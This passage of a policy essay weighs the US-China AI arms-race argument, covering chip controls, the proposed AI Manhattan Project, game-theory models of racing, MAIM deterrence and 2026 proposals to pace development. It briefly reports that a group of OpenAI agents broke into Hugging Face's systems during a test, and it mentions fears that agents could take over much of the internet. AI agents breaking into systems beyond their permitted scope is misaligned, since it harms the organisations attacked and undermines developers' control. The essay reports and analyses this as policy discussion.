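Neither number of chips is nearly enough to train a frontier model. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips to train V3, 128 times as many as the PLA laboratory requested and nearly 37 times as many as C4ADS found. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips. The laboratory wanted to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, which would just fit in the memory of two H100s, so the 16 chips the laboratory requested could run several copies.

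The small purchases are therefore reasonable evidence that Chinese institutions can get around the controls and that parts of the PLA want to run models on American chips, but not that the military has a large programme to train models. Both counts come from public documents, so they will miss secret purchases. C4ADS also found that buyers often hid chips inside large orders for other equipment. The real total could be much higher, but these counts can't show by how much.

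There is evidence of larger-scale evasion, but it is less clearly military. *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, cites a Reuters investigation that found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion using restricted Nvidia chips. That is well over a thousand times the value of the purchases C4ADS documented, although the Reuters figure covers whole projects and not just chips. The article also summarises the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which found that PLA-related organisations repeatedly sought Nvidia chips between 2019 and 2025 for purposes including cybersecurity and nuclear simulation. Chinese companies also used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and other countries, a loophole that American officials tried to close that week.

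The case for controls rests mainly on the commercial developers, but those developers can also build on published foreign models. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, which the PLA laboratory presumably meant, is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek retrained to reason better. Chip controls would not have kept Llama away from the PLA, because Meta had published it. New controls also cannot withdraw the Chinese models that PLA units already use for translation and document searches. New controls are more likely to affect future abilities, such as finding new software flaws, where a better model might make a large difference.

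The commission acknowledged in 2024 that the controls had also helped spur China to develop its own chips more quickly. Two years later, it still found Chinese military computing well short of what the PLA wanted and attributed much of the gap to American controls. The controls may therefore be working for now while making China less dependent on American chips later.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AI

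In November 2024 the commission shifted its focus from slowing China to speeding up the United States. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended, as its first item, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The proposal was less like the secret wartime bomb programme than its name suggests. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give a "DX rating" to products the project needed. Under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic, suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the government would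 have to work through contracts, as it had for the atomic bomb and the moon landings.

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the commission's proposal, judged that the United States led China in most of what AI development requires, including advanced chips, total computing power and models. It cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. It also quoted CSET researchers who found that most Chinese government investment funds failed to meet their ambitions.

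The commission saw the matter as urgent because it thought a country leading in certain technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor", especially where being first brought a lasting advantage. If AGI is such a technology, even a country with a comfortable lead has reason to hurry. But the argument then depends on whether a small lead in AGI would last, and the state of military-civil fusion does not settle that question.

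Kuiken also argued from uncertainty. He told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought. This is sensible advice for contingency planning, but it is hard to test as a reason to start a race, because a lack of evidence that China is ahead cannot count against it. The original Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb, and it continued after American investigators in Strasbourg found papers in late 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near having one.

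Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would take "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". His reply addressed who should control AGI, but not whether anyone could control it. He did accept that there were risks to confront along the way.

Congress did not create the programme, but in November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to use AI in scientific research. He compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, though it is much narrower than a race to AGI.

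### What companies asked for in the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House invited the public to comment on a planned national AI strategy. Of the submissions, OpenAI's relied most directly on Chinese state ties. OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", compared it to the telecommunications company Huawei and warned that the Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. OpenAI wanted relief from US state AI laws and a right to train on copyrighted material. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones could not.

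Other companies also cited competition with China but reached different conclusions, including on whether the United States should sell it more chips or fewer. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, government testing of models for security risks and a large expansion of electricity supply. Google also wanted federal law to override state AI rules, but complained that existing export rules put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. Meta argued that restricting open-weight models would give Chinese ones the market. Huang wanted to keep selling chips to China so that Chinese developers would continue to build on American technology.

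In July 2025 the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which declared "a race to achieve global dominance" and gave several of the companies part of what they wanted. It supported open-weight models, faster permits for data centres, stricter enforcement of chip controls and less federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules, but left out the copyright exemption. The plan also told the Pentagon to arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. This resembles the wartime priority in China's mobilisation law, but the plan relies on agreements made in advance.

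By 2026, officials worried about Americans using Chinese models as well as the PLA using American chips. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and other lawmakers warned that Chinese open-weight models could become as deeply embedded as Huawei's equipment once was, and called for an American alternative. The commission recommended independent security tests and time-limited permits for Chinese models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). It also wanted chip exporters to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that American customers needed.

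These proposals are in tension with the case for chip controls, because if PLA units benefit from any good model they can download, a better American open-weight model would help them too. The lawmakers may still be right that Americans would be safer with a domestic model, but policies against Chinese developers do not always hold back the PLA.

### The American example in Beijing

Chinese officials have also treated a rival company's success as a national challenge. In May 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go. Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", according to the commission's 2024 chapter. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan included military-civil fusion in AI, although AlphaGo had no military purpose.

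In 2014 the Pentagon began its Third Offset strategy, an attempt to preserve its military lead partly with commercial technology, and in 2015 it opened an office in Silicon Valley to buy from start-ups. Elsa Kania found in a 2017 study that PLA strategists followed these efforts closely and feared falling further behind. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's science commission, warned that those who did not disrupt would be disrupted. The science commission's "rapid response" group in Shenzhen does much the same work as the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office.

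The Chinese government makes the argument in broader terms in its policy documents. Its 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of "technological and institutional innovation in pursuit of absolute military superiority", warned that the PLA risked technological surprise and a widening gap, and called for greater efforts to modernise. In March 2023 the State Council said foreign "containment" made it necessary to speed up technological self-reliance. The American commission quoted this statement in the report that proposed the Manhattan Project.

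These documents mostly refer to American military innovation and trade restrictions, not to contracts with OpenAI or Google. A Chinese official who wanted to make Ford's argument today could cite plenty of public evidence, including the classified-network agreements and the technology executives commissioned as Army officers. But the official could just as easily repeat Ford's error by claiming that the American military automatically gets whatever an American company develops. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clear counterexample to that claim.

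In December 2024, a day after new American chip controls, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users. It also imposed a country-wide restriction of its own, stopping most sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. It suspended the country-wide restriction a year later.

### What the speakers gain

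| Speaker | Policy the argument supports | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| State and Commerce officials | Tighter controls on exports | Larger budgets and more authority |
| The congressional commission | An AGI programme | More influence over China policy |
| OpenAI | Fewer state rules, broader rights to data | Lower costs and weaker Chinese competition |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Fewer chips for Chinese competitors |
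| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | Chinese customers |
| PLA research institutes | Faster military modernisation | Funding and access to civilian technology |
| Huawei | Technological self-reliance | A protected market for its chips |

Some of these gains are easy to document. When Raimondo spoke in December 2023 of not letting China catch up, she also complained that her export-control bureau had a budget of $200 million, about the price of a few fighter jets. Jacob Helberg, one of the 12 commissioners who called for government contracts with AI companies, was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. In China, the city of Beijing has subsidised companies that buy domestic AI chips.

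Chinese observers apply this scrutiny to the American commission. In August, the commission warned that China's use of data could give China an advantage in AI. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), from the nationalist news site Guancha (观察者网), called the commission hawkish and accused it of hyping the danger. The article quoted the analyst Denis Simon, who said Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. The commission may be a participant, but that does not show it is wrong about data.

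A claim can be checked even if the person making it stands to profit. The PLA's request for 16 H100s is the same evidence whether a chipmaker's competitor or an independent researcher points it out. There are also commercial interests on the other side, since Nvidia would profit if the United States took the military risk less seriously. Some proposals would even burden the company making them, as when Anthropic asked for government testing that would apply to its own models.

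A speaker's motives matter more when the audience can't check the evidence. Readers can't inspect the classified annex to the House lawmakers' report, or the evidence behind the most serious accusation against DeepSeek, which came from an anonymous State Department official. Chinese readers have even less chance to check PLA claims about the American threat, because few people in China can safely contradict the armed forces in public.

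## Does the arms-race argument hold?

The arms-race argument is weaker than its supporters suggest. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, but the public evidence does not show that the Chinese government is racing to build general AI first. Racing could still be the right choice for the United States if a Chinese victory would be ruinous and a shared disaster is unlikely. If a disaster is fairly likely, each country does better by holding back, provided it has good reason to think the other will too.

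### The premises

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, summarises the thinking behind American strategy. Whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, so the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China chips. With its unstated steps added, the argument has four premises:

1. China's government is racing to build AGI and can use whatever its companies develop.
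2. The first country to build AGI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra danger that racing creates.
4. Only speed can prevent a Chinese victory, because agreements, threats and chip controls would not be enough.

The conclusion is that American companies and security agencies should work together to build AGI as quickly as they can.

Much of the evidence that people offer for a race to build AGI doesn't show that there is one. For example, a PLA unit that wants a DeepSeek model to translate documents is looking for useful software, as an army would whether or not its government was trying to build AGI.

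### Is China racing towards AGI?

Chinese policy documents mention general AI but mostly concern putting existing AI to use. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI and to its risks. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which is more typical, aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet those targets with models well behind the frontier.

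Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He warned that American talk of a race could bring one about and make cooperation on safety harder. Jacob Stokes reached a less clear-cut conclusion in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that the truth was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all of them. In his view, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not, and may never become, the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley.

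China's leading companies have more ambitious goals than those in the policy documents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would only be a step towards superintelligence. American developers have the same goal. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes at length a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who felt forced to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would develop their models anyway. Liu feared becoming obsolete and a future in which Anthropic controlled the best AI. This is good evidence that some Chinese engineers feel they are in a race, but the race Liu describes is between companies.

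AI spending is much lower in China than in the United States. Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. These figures leave out state money and what large companies invest in their own businesses. Alibaba announced in early 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent several times as much in 2025 alone.

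China also has far less computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. American export controls are partly responsible, so the shortage is weak evidence of what Beijing wants. But in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed, and officials urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's instead. A government trying to reach AGI first would probably have taken every chip it could get.

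These decisions make more sense if Beijing's priority is to stop depending on foreign suppliers. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) likewise finds that Chinese policymakers are focused on a self-reliant chip industry, efficiency and lower costs, and that China leads in "physical AI", such as robots. But Beijing could also be seeking self-reliance to prepare for a longer race. If it expects AGI to take ten years, it would be sensible to build its own chip industry first.

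The gap between the two countries' best models is small. Parrack puts the American lead in research at "a few months". In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese developers were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with those developers and was asking for tighter export controls at the time. If it is right about distillation, the gap is small partly because of American progress, since a company that learns from a competitor's model can stay close behind without the money or chips needed to overtake it.

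The public evidence therefore fits a Chinese government that wants AI widely used, wants its own chips and is becoming more interested in AGI. It does not rule out a secret programme, although a large one would need enormous numbers of chips, which China lacks and would find hard to hide. A Chinese analyst who applied the same tests to the United States would find stronger evidence of racing, including an official plan that declares a race for "global dominance" and companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

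### Would a lead be decisive?

The best-known case that a small lead in AI could decide a war is *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects AI to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into one or two. If research became ten times faster, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. Aschenbrenner thinks a democratic alliance should win the lead, protect its laboratories from spies and then offer China a deal.

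He also argues that a clear lead would help safety. Two countries that are level will both be afraid to stop and fix a dangerous model, while a country that is comfortably ahead can give up some of its lead to be careful. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly says democracies should lead so that they can shape the rules for AI, and describes their main task as not squandering the computing advantage they already have.

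If the leader is three months ahead, its research speeds up first, but the follower's speeds up too once its own AI can do research, and the follower reaches each stage three months after the leader. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those three months to do something like disable the follower's computers or weapons. The more plausible this is, the more reason the follower has to attack first.

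*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases its case against racing on this problem. It accepts two assumptions that make racing attractive: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first. A state that believed both would see a rival's approaching victory as a threat to its existence. The paper concludes that a race would make great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be so powerful can reject this conclusion but also has less reason to race.

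Stokes doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically. A government would first have to use it to create wealth, military strength or influence, and in some cases that might be too expensive or might not work. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this view. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to August 1949, but it could not prevent the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948 or building its own bomb. The comparison isn't conclusive, because AI, unlike the bomb, may be able to improve itself.

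Another problem is deciding what to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Bauschard still thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, since a democracy needs enough capability to defend itself. That is a reason to avoid falling far behind, which is much less demanding than reaching AGI first.

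### Two states and a shared disaster

Whether a state should race depends heavily on how dangerous racing is, as a simple game can illustrate. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Racing also creates some chance of a disaster that hurts both states equally, such as an AI system that escapes human control. To account for this risk, we subtract 10 times the chance of disaster from each state's points. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The table compares a world where racing is fairly safe with one where it is dangerous.

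| Choices | Fairly safe: 5% risk if one races, 10% if both do | Dangerous: 20% risk if one races, 25% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | Racer 3.5, other −0.5 | Racer 2, other −2 |
| Both race | 0 each | −1.5 each |

In the fairly safe world, racing is always the better choice. A state that races gets 3.5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 0 instead of −0.5 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions cannot solve it, but an agreement could if inspectors were likely to catch cheating and the penalty exceeded the half point that cheating gains.

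In the dangerous world, by contrast, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 3 from holding back and only 2 from racing, so neither has a reason to start. If the rival races, a state gets −1.5 from racing too and −2 from holding back, so neither wants to be left behind.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival races. Holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 3 − 5*p*, on average. Racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 1.5*p*, or 2 − 3.5*p*. Racing is therefore better only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to race.

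Suppose the true chance that the rival will race is 50 per cent. Holding back is then worth 0.5 on average and racing 0.25, so a well-informed government would hold back. If its advisers exaggerate the chance as 80 per cent, holding back seems to be worth −1 and racing −0.8, so the government races. The rival sees this and races too, because that is its best reply. Each ends up with −1.5 instead of a possible 3, and the rival's decision to race appears to confirm the advisers' estimate.

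The result depends on the assumed risks. With these payoffs, if one racer alone creates more than a 10 per cent chance of disaster, neither side gains by racing against a rival that holds back. If a second racer adds more than 10 percentage points to that risk, for example by raising it from 20 to 35 per cent, it is better to hold back even when the rival races.

The game also shows the best argument for racing. Some people think defeat by China would be far worse than the 0 points it scores here, because an authoritarian government could use AGI to dominate the world. If defeat scored −5 instead, a state in the dangerous world should race whenever it thought its rival more than about 15 per cent likely to race. Amodei's remark that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" is a judgement about how bad defeat would be. Chinese leaders may be just as afraid of American domination,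 which would lower their threshold for racing too.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence puts states in something like the dangerous world, which they call a "trust dilemma", and that cooperation is therefore achievable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of its contributors, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

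A government cannot run an experiment to find out which world it is in. In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey had no question about how much of that danger came from racing. Newer evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Parrack notes that OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. These incidents show that developers cannot fully control their current models, but no one can derive a percentage risk from them.

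### How much caution does a lead buy?

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead leaves room for caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this idea in a model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (perfect safety). Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution.

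Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know everything about each other, and the leader is ahead in skill by *d*. If the leader chooses caution *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own caution to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, because that is roughly the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower stays behind only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which requires *s* to be no more than *d*/*e*.

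The leader's caution can therefore be at most *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its caution is 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows caution of 0.5. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be perfectly safe. Aschenbrenner is right that a larger lead helps, but halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A policy that widens the lead but also makes the rival more hostile could leave both sides no safer.

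Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding more teams can increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger can also increase as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that a small cut in caution would put it in front.

This seems to contradict the two-state game, where better information could prevent a race, but the two models involve different kinds of information. Every team in the 2013 model has already decided to compete, so facts about capabilities only help it judge how much safety to sacrifice. In the two-state game, a government learns whether its rival intends to race. An intelligence agency that reports only the latest Chinese test scores may therefore make its government more reckless, while evidence that China is delaying a dangerous training run could make it more cautious.

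### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's arms programme in this way before. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

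Spy satellites began to return photographs of Soviet territory that August. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 missiles. The Soviet Union actually had about four ready to fire, while the United States had dozens.

The 1958 estimate was of what Soviet industry had the capacity to build, but many readers treated it as a forecast of what it would build. People make the same mistake when they infer from the Chinese state's legal power over companies that it is using that power to race. Soviet leaders encouraged the original error. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages because he wanted to seem stronger than he was. Chinese and American officials who announce their lead in AI may have similar motives.

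The build-up continued after American officials learned that the missile gap was false. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Belief in the gap was only one cause. The Air Force and its suppliers wanted the missiles anyway, and the Soviet retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962 gave Moscow a strong reason to catch up. But that belief had helped make a large American force seem necessary, and Soviet planners then had to respond to a real force.

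AI capabilities are harder to assess than missile stockpiles, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model running inside it. A false alarm or false reassurance about Chinese AI could therefore last longer than the missile gap scare did.

### What defence looks like from the other side

AI policy already shows signs of a security dilemma. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to slow down. It also asked the American government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Amodei presented the plan as a way to make AI safer without giving up the American lead. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility within days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

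The ministry had commercial reasons to object, since Chinese companies want the chips. But its suspicion is also understandable, because under the proposal the leader would slow down a little while the follower lost access to equipment. From Beijing, that looks like a plan to make the lead permanent.

Even cautious American advice can alarm a Chinese reader. Stokes recommends diplomatic channels with China, with AGI on the agenda. In the same list, Stokes recommends that the United States rehearse how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each suggestion is a reasonable precaution, but a Chinese planner who read them together would have reason to hide China's best work and protect it with force. American planners would react the same way if a Chinese institute proposed stealing from OpenAI.

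*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so both governments have more at stake there if they believe the next few years of AI development will decide who dominates the century.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries have a third choice besides racing and trusting each other, described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country came close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary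 by destroying data centres. They expect this threat to deter every country from trying. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, as strategists described nuclear deterrence, and are not calling for attacks.

Deterrence changes the payoffs in the two-state game. In the fairly safe world, a state gains half a point by racing against a rival that holds back. If the threat of sabotage lowers its payoff by more than half a point on average, it no longer gains by racing. The threat has to be credible, but neither side has to trust the other's promises.

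*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising because it leads both sides to slow down instead of speeding up, as they do in a race. But it also identifies serious weaknesses. A threat to sabotage a rival's project could escalate into war, and deterrence would probably delay the most advanced systems without stopping them for good. If countries protected their AI projects well enough against hackers, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

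MAIM also risks false alarms, because the approach of superintelligence might be harder to detect than a missile launch. Stokes warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. A government that wrongly believed its rival was weeks from superintelligence might attack an ordinary data centre, while one that waited for certainty might act too late. MAIM therefore needs good information about the rival at least as much as an agreement would.

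### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means developing more capable AI later than would otherwise be possible, though not necessarily stopping, so that safety work can keep up.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. One was that AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, and that democracies coordinate their own limits, then try to coordinate with authoritarian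 governments and check compliance.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with principles for American law, including risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait before a much more capable model can help build its successor. According to Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter about the AI industry, the government could also block an internal training run, and limits would depend on a model's capabilities rather than the computing power used to train it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own. Amodei proposes a much longer wait for the law, 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

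Amodei favours restraint at home and pressure on China. He rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking.

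Critics reply that the American lead is too small to give any of it up, a view Leavy (2026) takes in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If the lead were six months, a single 90-day wait could use up half of it, but only if Chinese developers kept moving at the same speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. They also do original research, so they would still make some progress, and the wait would shorten the lead by somewhere between nothing and 90 days.

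Parrack thinks the critics are worried about the wrong lead. A spy who copied an American model could erase a research lead of a few months overnight, but nobody can steal the United States' computing power, which is nine times China's. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the difference in computing power because researchers can't run every experiment at once. The developer could use part of this advantage for safety work and still keep up.

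The same advantage would also apply to using AI. If China spent half its computing power on research and a single American project matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). If three American companies each had to match it separately, the ratio would still be 15 to 1. These figures depend on export controls continuing to work, and computing power alone does not win wars. But they are a serious objection to the claim that the United States cannot risk any delay.

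It also matters who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection by giving that power to a government agency. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. According to Parekh, their proposal gives government no role and has no means of enforcement.

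Amodei's plan is least convincing on China's reasons to cooperate. Export controls may make it less risky for the United States to pace itself, because a rival with fewer chips is less able to exploit the delay. But they also increase what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Chinese leaders would have more reason to join if the same capability limits applied to both countries and American restraint began before a deal. Anthropic's delays are a small start, but a company's promise doesn't bind its government or its competitors.

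The two governments have begun to talk about AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) still saw little sign of an arms control agreement. In September an OpenAI executive called communication between the countries a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). By November Amodei was welcoming American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it cannot limit what either side builds.

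### Defence without racing

Most of the work that frontier developers and security agencies do together would be worth doing even if China shut down its AI industry. Criminals would still use models to find flaws in hospital software, and terrorists might still ask them about pathogens. Testing for these dangers, repairing software and moving to safer encryption do not require anyone to build AGI sooner.

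Protecting models from theft makes racing less necessary. If Chinese developers cannot copy an American model, an American company can take longer over its safety tests without handing the result to a competitor. China could likewise be more patient if it trusted its own defences. Security could have the opposite effect under MAIM, which depends on each side being able to sabotage the other. A country that made its laboratories impossible to hack could remove the threat that was keeping both countries cautious, so it might have to combine better security with an agreement or some form of inspection.

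A developer can also supply the military without racing. An army that buys a finished model to sort intelligence reports does not need its supplier to train the next one faster. But an order that put AGI projects ahead of other customers for chips would be meant to speed up development, as would a decision to skip a safety test because a Chinese model was about to come out. Justifying either policy requires the arms-race argument, including its doubtful claims about Chinese intentions.

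The NSA both attacks and defends computer networks, so a Chinese observer cannot easily tell whether it wants early access to a model to protect American banks or to break into Chinese ones. The United States could make the defensive purpose more believable by publishing patches quickly and warning foreigners who use the affected software. China could do the same with the software flaws that its companies must report to the industry ministry.

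Security agencies also have skills that an agreement to slow down would need. They can trace smuggled chips, estimate the computing power of a data centre and test what a model can do. American agencies use these skills mainly to measure China's progress and hold it back. They could also use them to check whether both countries were keeping to a limit, although both would have to accept some kind of inspection.
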